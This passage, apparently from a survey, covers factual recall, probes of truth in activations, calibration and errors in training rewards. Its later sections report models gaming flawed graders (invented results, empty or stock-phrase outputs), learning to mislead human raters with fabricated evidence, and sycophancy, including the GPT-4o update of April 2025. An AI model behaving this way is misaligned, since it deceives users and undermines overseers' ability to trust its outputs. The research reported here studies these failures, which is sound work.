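*Inside-Out* pairs each correct answer with each incorrect one and measures knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. In one example, two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. The probability of generating an answer ranks three pairs correctly, P(True) ranks five, and the probe ranks all eight. The model would usually give the wrong answer, "BMW", although its activations contained enough information to rank both correct answers first.

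### Correct answers that a model rarely gives

The full experiment tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and added the reference answer if it was missing. They trained the probe on other questions, so it could not have learned the test answers. On average, the probe's score for knowledge was 40% higher than the best score based on the model's output. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

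In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every incorrect one even though the model had not generated it once in 1,000 attempts. Sampling more answers and choosing the best is therefore of limited use, as the average accuracy of the three models shows:

| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Probe's choice among 1,000 samples | 23.7% |
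| Probe's choice with the reference answer added | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice among 1,000 samples | 44.3% |

The last row also shows the limits of the probe. The samples contained a right answer for 44.3% of the questions, but the probe picked one for only 23.7%. Some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses, which the activations would not distinguish from wrong answers.

Many failures occur at the first token of the answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected 40–50% of the errors made by each of 13 models, including those with 70 and 72 billion parameters. It corrected a smaller share for the three weakest models, down to a fifth. Giving the models a random first token lowered accuracy.

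A first token also reveals part of the answer, since "Vol" rules out most companies. To control for this, Sok and colleagues compared right beginnings with wrong ones that fitted the same type of answer and to which the model had assigned equal probability. The models continued the right beginnings with more confidence. But they rarely produced the right beginnings on their own, and searching over possible first characters helped little because the models favored their own wrong beginnings.

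A reasoning trace can recover some of the same facts without a hint. Calderon and colleagues found that, in models trained to reason, traces recovered 40–65% of the facts a model had stored but could not recall directly, and only 5–20% of the facts it had not stored. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro still failed to recall 11–12% of all the facts. The traces made right answers more consistent across attempts, so the gain did not come simply from a wider range of guesses.

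It is less obvious why reasoning helps with a question such as where a band first played, which requires no deduction. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning traces with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. With this filler, accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on a second set of questions. The extra computation therefore helped even when the text was meaningless, although very long filler helped less.

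Real reasoning traces helped more than filler text, mainly because they contained related facts. The researchers extracted a short list of these facts, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and put the list in the prompt. With reasoning switched off, the model regained most of the benefit. But invented facts in a trace made a false final answer more likely, which gives developers a reason to check the facts in a trace even when the question needs no reasoning.

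### Separating true from false statements

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a general signal of truth in the LLaMA-2 models. They used simple statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means and which of two numbers is larger. Their probe compares the average activations for true and false statements:

direction = average for true statements − average for false statements

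A new statement scores higher the further its activations lie in this direction. Probes trained only on number comparisons classified the Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models.

Such a probe might detect likely text instead of true text. To separate the two, Marks and Tegmark used negated statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country, which makes the sentence false. Across the negated translations, truth and probability correlated at −0.89. Probes trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some of these sets, so the truth probes must have used something other than likelihood.

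The researchers also tested whether the model uses this signal. They shifted the activations for false statements in the "true" direction and asked the model to label each statement. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the best direction closed 85% of the gap between its responses to false and true statements. The opposite shift, applied to true statements, closed 97% of the gap. However, a direction based only on likely and unlikely text closed 70% and 54% of the gap in the same two tests, which the researchers could not explain. The intervention is therefore weaker evidence that the signal represents truth than the negated statements are.

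Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, applied probes to answers that models had generated themselves. The signal of correctness was strongest at the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On trivia questions, a probe on Mistral-7B-Instruct reached 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best method based on output probabilities.

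They then used the probe to choose among 30 sampled answers. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points on some kinds of question, including those the model usually got wrong but sometimes got right.

When trained on one set of factual questions, these probes worked on others, but on different kinds of task they rarely did better than output probabilities. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have several signals of truth, each tied to a skill. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), however, found that in capable models, probes trained on simple statements also worked on logical variations of them and on short question answering. Weaker models had no consistent signal. The paper did not test whether models use the signal when they answer.

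Next-token training can produce a signal that separates true statements from false ones, without any labels for truth. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), a small model trained on artificial text first memorised facts and then developed this signal. The proposed explanation is that the model infers truth as a hidden property of the text, which could help it predict the next token if, for example, a document with one false statement is likely to contain others.

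### Truth, common belief and recall

People are nearly always right about cities and countries, so a probe trained on statements about them could be detecting either truth or common belief, as Marks and Tegmark acknowledge. Separating the two requires statements on which most of the training text is wrong, such as the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Krestnikov's experiments suggest that a model may have no signal for a probe to find in such cases, since his models did not generally favour the truth over a consistent false rule that appeared equally often in the training data.

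*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested a related explanation, that probes detect whether a model is recalling something it learned about the subject. A model may give Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago instead of Honolulu because his name often appears near "Chicago" in the training text. If a model names Portland as the birthplace of someone it has no information about, the answer does not come from such an association.

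To tell these errors apart, the researchers blocked the model's access to the subject's name at the point where it produced the answer, and measured how much its probabilities changed. They counted a wrong answer as association-driven if the change was larger than the average for right answers. Of Llama-3-8B's 12,293 answers, 3,506 were right, 1,406 were association-driven errors and 7,381 were other errors.

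| Llama-3-8B | Association-driven errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for telling them from right answers | 0.48–0.69 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Share of all answers about the least-viewed subjects | 1% | 94% |
| Share of all answers about the most-viewed subjects | 14% | 34% |

Detection methods worked well when the model had little relevant information, but some were no better than chance on errors that came from a strong association. Such errors made up about 1% of errors on the least-viewed subjects and 29% on the most-viewed ones. A probe that works well on obscure questions may therefore miss many errors on subjects people often ask about.

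Right answers and association-driven errors are similar partly because of how Cheang and colleagues sorted them, since both kinds of answer depend on access to the subject's name. However, changing the activations at other points in the model gave the same pattern.

Other work suggests that probes fall short of measuring truth. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) argues that they may detect what a model treats as true, which can differ from what is true. In its experiments, this signal predicted whether a model would retract a wrong answer. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a probe with only two categories has none for statements the model has too little information to judge. Such a probe may confidently classify a claim about an unknown person as true or false.

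Further training can also change what a model treats as plausible. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models trained on generated documents meant to implant particular claims. The trained models rated documents on the implanted subject as more realistic than the original model did.

### Confidence before and after training with rewards

A model's judgement of its own answers is another possible source of information about truth, and it doesn't require access to activations. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested this in Anthropic's models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters. After next-token training, the largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. When the 52-billion-parameter modelEstimated the probability that its own answers were true, or P(True), the answers it rated above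 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general.

The results depended on the format. Replacing one option with "none of the above" reduced accuracy and calibration. Without example questions in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each training question and used the share that were correct as the target. The largest model predicted an 18% chance of correctly answering which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. The prediction rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer, although this training had never included such articles.

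A model might make these predictions just by judging how hard a question is for anyone. To check, the researchers compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text. On questions that only model A answered correctly, A predicted a 46% chance of success on average and B predicted 41%. On questions that only B answered correctly, A predicted 41% and B predicted 48%. Each model had some information about its own abilities, but the differences were small.

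Training with rewards can damage calibration, as it did for GPT-4. One reason is that it concentrates probability on whatever earns the most reward. Kadavath and colleagues found the same problem in models trained on human preferences, but largely fixed it by raising the temperature to 2.5. If a model gives one of two options a 99% probability, that temperature lowers the odds from 99:1 to about 6:1, or 86%. Changing the temperature never alters the order of the options, so the models had mostly kept their ranking of the answers but become overconfident in it.

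Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier training might harm calibration in ways that changing the temperature cannot fix. Newer results show that the effect depends on the reward and the test. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, right-or-wrong rewards improved calibration on the training task but worsened it on other tests. They measured the confidence that the model states in words, whereas Kadavath and colleagues used token probabilities, so the results are not directly comparable.

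### Example answers that the model cannot support

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that training a model on answers it does not know teaches it to make things up. This can happen even when all the example answers are true. Suppose people write correct answers to 100 questions, and the model has already stored 60 of the facts. For those 60 questions, training strengthens the link between the stored fact and a direct answer. For the other 40, the model has no stored fact to connect to the answer, but it can still reduce its loss by learning to give a confident answer of the right form. A model in the birthday example lowers its loss in the same way, by naming dates instead of abstaining.

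Conversely, if someone writes "I don't know" as the example answer to a question the model could have answered, training teaches the model to withhold information. Good example answers therefore depend on what a particular model has stored as well as on what is true.

According to *Inside-Out*, a 2024 study with the same lead author found that fine-tuning on new facts can cause a model to give false answers about facts it previously knew. This supports Schulman's conclusion that true examples can make a model less reliable. The model may still hold the old facts, since some work has found traces of them in the activations of fine-tuned models that could no longer recall them.

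One remedy is to train a model to abstain on questions it gets wrong, but how well this works depends on the kind of error. Cheang and colleagues trained models to refuse questions they had got wrong and keep answering those they had got right. After training on errors not driven by a strong association, the model refused 82% of test questions of that kind. For association-driven errors, it refused only 33%, because its activations on them were much like those for right answers. It is therefore easier to train a model to abstain when it lacks information than when an association misleads it.

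### How much information a reward carries

A reward can add a new fact only if the model produces the right answer and the grader confirms it. Suppose a model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates and a grader marks one guess. A mark of "right" settles the date, but a mark of "wrong" rules out only one possibility. The average information in the mark is

−(1/365) log₂(1/365) − (364/365) log₂(364/365) ≈ 0.027 bits

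A sentence that states the date provides about 8.5 bits (log₂ 365), roughly 300 times as much information as a right-or-wrong grade on a random guess. In both cases the information comes from outside the model, because the grader needs the right date to mark the guess.

Rewards are much better suited to facts that the model has stored but seldom gives. If the right answer appears in even a few of its attempts, training can make it more common. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) argues that, by default, models do not reason in the best way to recall facts. Adding a cue to the prompt raised recall for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b by 1.1% on one set of trivia questions and 1.3% on another, but reduced the mathematical accuracy of three models. Rewarding verifiably correct answers during training also improved the models' access to stored facts.

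A higher score after training does not prove that the model learned anything from the rewards. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues found that rewarding answers at random, or even rewarding wrong answers, could still raise scores. A random reward contains no information about which answer is right. If every response has the same average reward, the gradient for each response i, pᵢ × (rᵢ − J), is zero on average, where pᵢ is the response's probability, rᵢ is its reward and J is the expected reward across responses.

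The improvement from random rewards must therefore come from something else in the training procedure that strengthens abilities or habits the model already has. Random rewards could not teach the model a new fact, such as a birthday it had never seen. One possible cause is GRPO's limit on the size of each update, because its effects need not cancel out even when those of the rewards do. Comparing a model only before and after training cannot rule out this source of improvement, but an experiment that includes a random reward can.

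### Whether training with rewards exceeds the base model

Yue and colleagues (2025) helped start a dispute over whether training with rewards gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more often. They compared models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. For one question with a probability p of success on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Chance of success per attempt | pass@1 | pass@100 |
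|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 2% | 2% | 87% |
| 90% | 90% | almost 100% |

If training raises a model's chance of success from 2% to 90%, users see a huge improvement, but the original model would usually have found the answer within 100 attempts. In that sense, training has mostly made an existing ability more reliable. If training instead raises the chance from 0.01% to 90%, the model can now give an answer that was practically out of reach. Training can also reduce pass@100, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds, by eliminating rare but successful approaches, even as average accuracy rises.

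The small base model in Chaudhry's experiments could already solve nearly every test problem within 64 attempts, so almost none were left for it to learn to solve through training. This supports the view that rewards make existing abilities more reliable, at least on those problems.

*Thinking to Recall* found evidence that, on factual questions, reasoning can do more than make already likely answers more frequent. It tested three models that can answer with or without a reasoning trace, using up to 100 attempts per question. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets of questions, and the gain was often larger with more attempts. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA questions, it nearly doubled pass@k in some cases. If reasoning had only made likely answers more frequent, the gain should have shrunk with more attempts.

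The gain was no larger on questions that required several steps than on simple ones, which suggests that reasoning helped the models recall facts and not just combine them. The models had no access to search, so any facts they did not infer or guess must have been in their parameters. The experiment shows that reasoning can help a model recall facts it would otherwise miss. It does not show how much of that ability came from training with rewards, because it compared two ways of using the same finished model, not the model before and after that training.

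A high pass@k can also reflect lucky guesses rather than knowledge. A model that guesses birthdays at random has a 24% chance of naming the right date at least once in 100 attempts. For questions with only a few plausible answers, a high pass@100 is weak evidence of what a model has stored. Each question in the second set in *Thinking to Recall* had many possible answers, which makes lucky guesses less likely.

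## What happens when the marks given in training are wrong

The marks given in training come from people, reference answers, programs or other models, and they contain errors of their own. Training can tolerate a good deal of random error in the marks, but errors that follow a pattern can do far more damage because a model can learn to produce whatever the grader wrongly approves.

### Where the marks come from

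If every mark is 0 or 1, training maximises the probability that the grader approves the response. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) treats correctness as a separate quantity that is not part of the training objective.

The table lists common sources of marks, roughly from the most to the least reliable. The figures for automatic graders come from *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in these graders. The figures for people come from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), in which raters had three minutes to check each answer about a long text.

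| Source of the mark | What it checks | Examples of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Whether a formal proof establishes a formal statement | Accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement |
| Comparison with a reference answer | Whether the two answers match | Rejects 7–14% of correct answers in mathematics and 42–65% in general science |
| Software tests | Whether a program works on chosen inputs | A wrong program could pass the tests for 28.5% of sampled tasks |
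| Language model as judge | Whether the response seems right | Accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones in mathematics |
| Person with little time | Whether the response seems right | Accepted 41–47% of wrong answers, and 65–70% after the model had trained for approval |

The order is only approximate, since an expert with enough time can be more reliable than a weak judge model. Even a proof checker depends on someone translating the question into a formal statement. When one system used a language model for this step, only 84.5% of the answers it approved were correct.

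Most factual questions have no formal proof and no software test, so their marks have to come from reference answers, judge models or people.

### Errors in reference answers

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) describes how SimpleQA's reference answers were checked. One person wrote each question and answer with a link to a supporting web page, and a second person answered the question independently. The designers kept the question only if the two answers matched. This catches many errors, but two people who rely on the same mistaken source will still agree.

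*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) checked 1,218 of the questions against further sources. It dropped 145 of them (12%) because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed, and corrected some others. The share dropped would probably be lower for the whole benchmark, because the selection favoured questions that three leading models had all answered wrongly, and a faulty reference answer makes every model look wrong.

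The grading program also made mistakes when the reference answer was correct. The original grader marked a model wrong for answering that 8,333 UN Volunteers served in 2019, when the reference answer was 8,282. Haas and colleagues replaced such reference figures with acceptable ranges, which raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the same 1,073 questions from 56.5 to 58.4.

A wrong reference answer in training rewards the model for a false answer and withholds the reward for the true one. Earlier work had reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned almost as well from wrong reference answers as from right ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that about 16% of those "wrong" answers were correct. After they removed these, training on the rest gave an accuracy 9 points lower on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, than training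 on correct answers, and no better than rewarding the model just for putting its answer in a box.

The wrong answers in this experiment were the model's own earlier mistakes, so it could match them easily, and it received more than twice as much reward as it did with correct references. Training on random numbers also reduced accuracy, to 7–28 points below that of the untrained model, even though the model would rarely match those numbers.

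People's mistakes also reduced accuracy. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. They trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on the original and corrected versions. The models were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original version.

### Why training tolerates random errors

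Suppose a grader approves a correct response with probability a and a wrong one with probability b, regardless of anything else about the response. If the model is right with probability p, its average reward is b + p(a − b). The expected advantages are then

correct response: a − [b + p(a − b)] = (1 − p)(a − b)

wrong response: b − [b + p(a − b)] = −p(a − b)

Suppose a fraction p of a model's responses are correct, the grader gives a reward of 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, and a response's advantage is its reward minus the average reward. With a perfect grader, the advantage is 1 − p for correct responses and −p for wrong ones. If the grader instead approves a fraction a of correct responses and a fraction b of wrong ones, both advantages are multiplied by a − b on average. Training therefore still favours correct responses as long as the grader approves them more often than wrong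 ones. A grader that approves 80% of correct responses and 10% of wrong ones reduces the average advantages to 70% of their full size.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses how wrong marks affect GRPO. In its idealised model, accuracy rises towards 100% if a is greater than b, though more slowly than with a perfect grader. If a equals b, the language model learns nothing, and if a is less than b, its accuracy falls towards zero. Experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on programming tasks showed the same turning point. Because real training is finite, slower learning can still leave the model less accurate. With a − b at 0.3, it reached an accuracy of about 15 or 16%, compared with 20.8% when the marks were correct.

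Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 even when 40% of the training questions had reversed marks. With correct marks it reached 75.9%. But in the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the marks were reversed, which the formula does not predict.

If developers know the error rates, they can correct for them on average. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) replaces each mark R with

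(R − b) / (a − b)

For a = 0.8 and b = 0.1, an approval becomes +1.29 and a rejection −0.14. Correct responses then receive an average mark of 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, or 1, and wrong responses receive an average of 0. In the paper's experiments, this correction kept results close to those of training with correct marks, but it assumes that errors don't depend on the question. Zhu and Kang tried a related correction on wrong reference answers, using the true error rates, and found no consistent benefit.

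### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

Two graders with the same overall error rates can have very different effects on training. Suppose 20% of a model's responses are correct, 8% are wrong and contain the word "python", and 72% are wrong and don't contain it. Both graders approve 80% of correct responses and 10% of wrong ones, but the second grader approves wrong responses only when they contain "python".

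| Response | Share | Expected mark if errors are random | Expected mark if errors depend on the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Wrong, with "python" | 8% | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Wrong, without "python" | 72% | 0.1 | 0 |

The model gets the most reward from the first grader by being correct, and from the second by giving wrong answers that contain "python". As these wrong answers become more common, the second grader's rate of false approval rises from 10% towards 100%. An error rate measured before training does not predict this rise.

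Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the effect of wrong marks in training on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Their grader marked answers correctly, except that it also approved every response containing a chosen word. When the word was "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under correct marks. When it was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

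The difference came from the text that accompanied each word. Responses that began with "Certainly" usually did the sum properly. Responses with "python" contained code, which the model could not run, followed by an invented result.

In another test, the grader approved any answer close enough to the right one. By about step 50 it was approving nearly every response, so the marks no longer distinguished good responses from bad and progress stalled. The researchers then halved the range of accepted answers by allowing errors in only one direction. This grader made fewer mistakes at the start, but training ended with lower accuracy.

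Wrongly rejecting correct answers was less harmful. When the grader rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. An OLMo model added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. In both cases the error delayed learning but didn't prevent it, because the models learned to give correct answers that the grader accepted.

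Occasional correct marking helped, but the amount needed depended on the error. Egashira and colleagues overcame most of the stall in progress by using a perfect grader at one step in ten, but they had to use it at every second step to prevent a collapse.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that most experiments that find training robust to wrong marks use random errors, while real graders repeat the same mistakes on the same tasks. Not all such mistakes are easy to exploit. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, incomplete software tests raised the training reward by about 8 points but made almost no difference to accuracy on new problems, and false approvals did not become more common over 800 training steps.

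### Language models as judges

Judge models have weaknesses that a model can learn to exploit during training. Some have approved a response containing only a colon. In one training run from Gupta and Joshi's review, 94% of the model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge tended to approve. In another experiment, training collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly because the model learned to give empty responses.

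A more accurate judge helps up to a point. In one comparison, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Adding judges helps less than one might expect, because they make many of the same mistakes. Nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent judges.

A model can also supply its own marks, for example by treating its most common answer to each question as the reference answer. This can work briefly even when many of the reference answers are wrong. At the start of one run, only 37% of the reference answers were right, but 92% of the marks were correct, because most wrong answers differed from the reference answer and so were correctly marked wrong. In a longer run from another study, the share of correct marks fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps.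 The reward kept rising because the model's answers matched each other more often, even though fewer of them were right.

### Raters who prefer agreement

People can also make errors that follow a pattern. Suppose raters approve a persuasive falsehood 60% of the time and an unwelcome truth 50% of the time. If a model gives the truth with probability 0.7 and the falsehood with probability 0.3, its average reward is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53. The advantage, which is the expected reward for an answer minus this average, is −0.03 for the truth and +0.07 for the falsehood. Training therefore makes the falsehood more probable, even though the model initially told the truth more often.

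This small difference in approval can have a large effect. With the penalty for change set at β = 0.04, as in DeepSeekMath, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the falsehood by exp(0.1/0.04), or about 12, which raises its probability from 30% to 84%.

Adding more raters would not solve the problem. If five independent raters voted on each response, a majority would approve the falsehood 68% of the time and the truth still only 50% of the time. Voting removes random disagreement, so a preference the raters share has more effect on the result.

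Sycophancy is when a model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a cause in 15,000 comparisons in which people had chosen the more helpful of two responses. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response people chose, though people also favoured truthful responses.

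The researchers then wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. They compared responses that convincingly agreed with the user against responses that corrected the mistake. The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, scored the agreeing response above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction higher if it came with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing response higher 45% of the time. The agreeing responses were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked each from 4,096 samples using another reward model. People who could not look anything up also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably for harder misconceptions.

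In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured this preference in three collections of human comparisons. HH-RLHF is the collection Sharma and colleagues used.

| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Equally | Less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
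| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Much of the preference was for agreement with users who were right. For valid factual claims, the gaps in the three datasets were 14.5, 14.2 and 4.1 points. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, they were 3.4, 23.4 and −2.3 points, so Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred responses that agreed less. These results weaken the idea that people generally reward flattery. But a reward model trained on many valid claims could still learn to reward agreement, and do so for false claims too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on the datasets to test this.

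Researchers tested how instructions to a judge model affect sycophancy. They asked Claude Opus to write marking instructions for 20 desirable qualities. The instructions for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", although the request had not mentioned agreement. For each quality, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model with these instructions and another with instructions that favoured the opposite quality. After 1,000 steps, models trained to show the desirable qualities inappropriately agreed with users in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for models trained to show the opposite qualities. The gap had grown steadily during training. The researchers chose qualities likely to have this effect, so the result shows what can happen rather than what is typical. Randomly chosen qualities gave mixed results.

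### More convincing without being more correct

Wen and colleagues tested whether training for approval makes false answers harder for people to detect. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with reward models based on human judgements. In the other task, a model of the same size wrote programs. The researchers rewarded it for passing two simple tests, because raters had mostly relied on a few simple tests to check programs.

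Raters then judged responses from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct judgements. The last column covers only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong responses approved |
|---|---|---|---|
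| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements on similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. With the reward model based on similar answers, raters were wrong more often than if they had chosen between the two answers at random. The trained model learned to quote selectively from the passage, invent supporting evidence and make consistent arguments for false answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

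Raters with more time or better tools would probably catch more of these errors, and the models were small. But nobody had instructed the models to mislead, and one of the reward models was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena users, a widely used source.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar problem affected ChatGPT users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model. Users complained that it flattered them and endorsed harmful decisions, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In its first note, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

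In a longer account, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 0.1 higher than a flattering one, while the user ratings score the flattering answer 0.3 higher. If training adds the two rewards, the flattering answer scores higher overall once the ratings have more than a third of the main reward's weight.

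OpenAI called this an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and the company did not publish an experiment separating their effects.

### Whether steps are easier to mark than answers

Marking the steps can prevent a lucky answer from earning full credit, but only if those marks are reliable, and their reliability depends on the subject.

| Subject | Marking the final answer | Marking the steps |
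|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Easy with a reference answer | A program can check the calculations, but not always the choice of method |
| Formal proof | No reference answer if the question is open | A proof checker can test each step |
| Programming | Tests catch many errors but miss some | No general way to check the reasoning behind the code |
| History and biography | Needs a reliable source | Needs a reliable source for each factual claim |

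Even in mathematics, many step labels are wrong. DeepSeekMath reports that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, the set of 800,000 step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected. If labels were independent and 95% accurate, all the labels in a ten-step solution would be correct only about 60% of the time. But each wrong label affects the credit for one step, not for the whole response.

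Process reward models can also reward style over logic. In one study from Gupta and Joshi's review, a model lost 43% of the reward it had gained in training when the researchers reworded its responses. In another, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on a process reward model's scores fell from 71% to 31% on GSM8K. Using the process reward model only when every sampled answer was wrong prevented the drop.

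Automated checks are safer when they cover the reasoning itself. On a set of logic puzzles, models had to find a general rule, but the grader tested only whether their answer gave the right label to each example. One model learned to list the labels instead, and did so on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. A stricter check of the rule prevented this. Kim and colleagues used a fixed format for chess analyses, which likewise let a program find and check each claim.

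For factual questions, marking the steps can require more outside evidence than marking the answer. In the question about Fleming's Nobel Prize, a grader marking the final answer needs only the number 17, which someone can work out once and check carefully. A grader marking the steps needs a source for both dates and for any other fact the model mentions.
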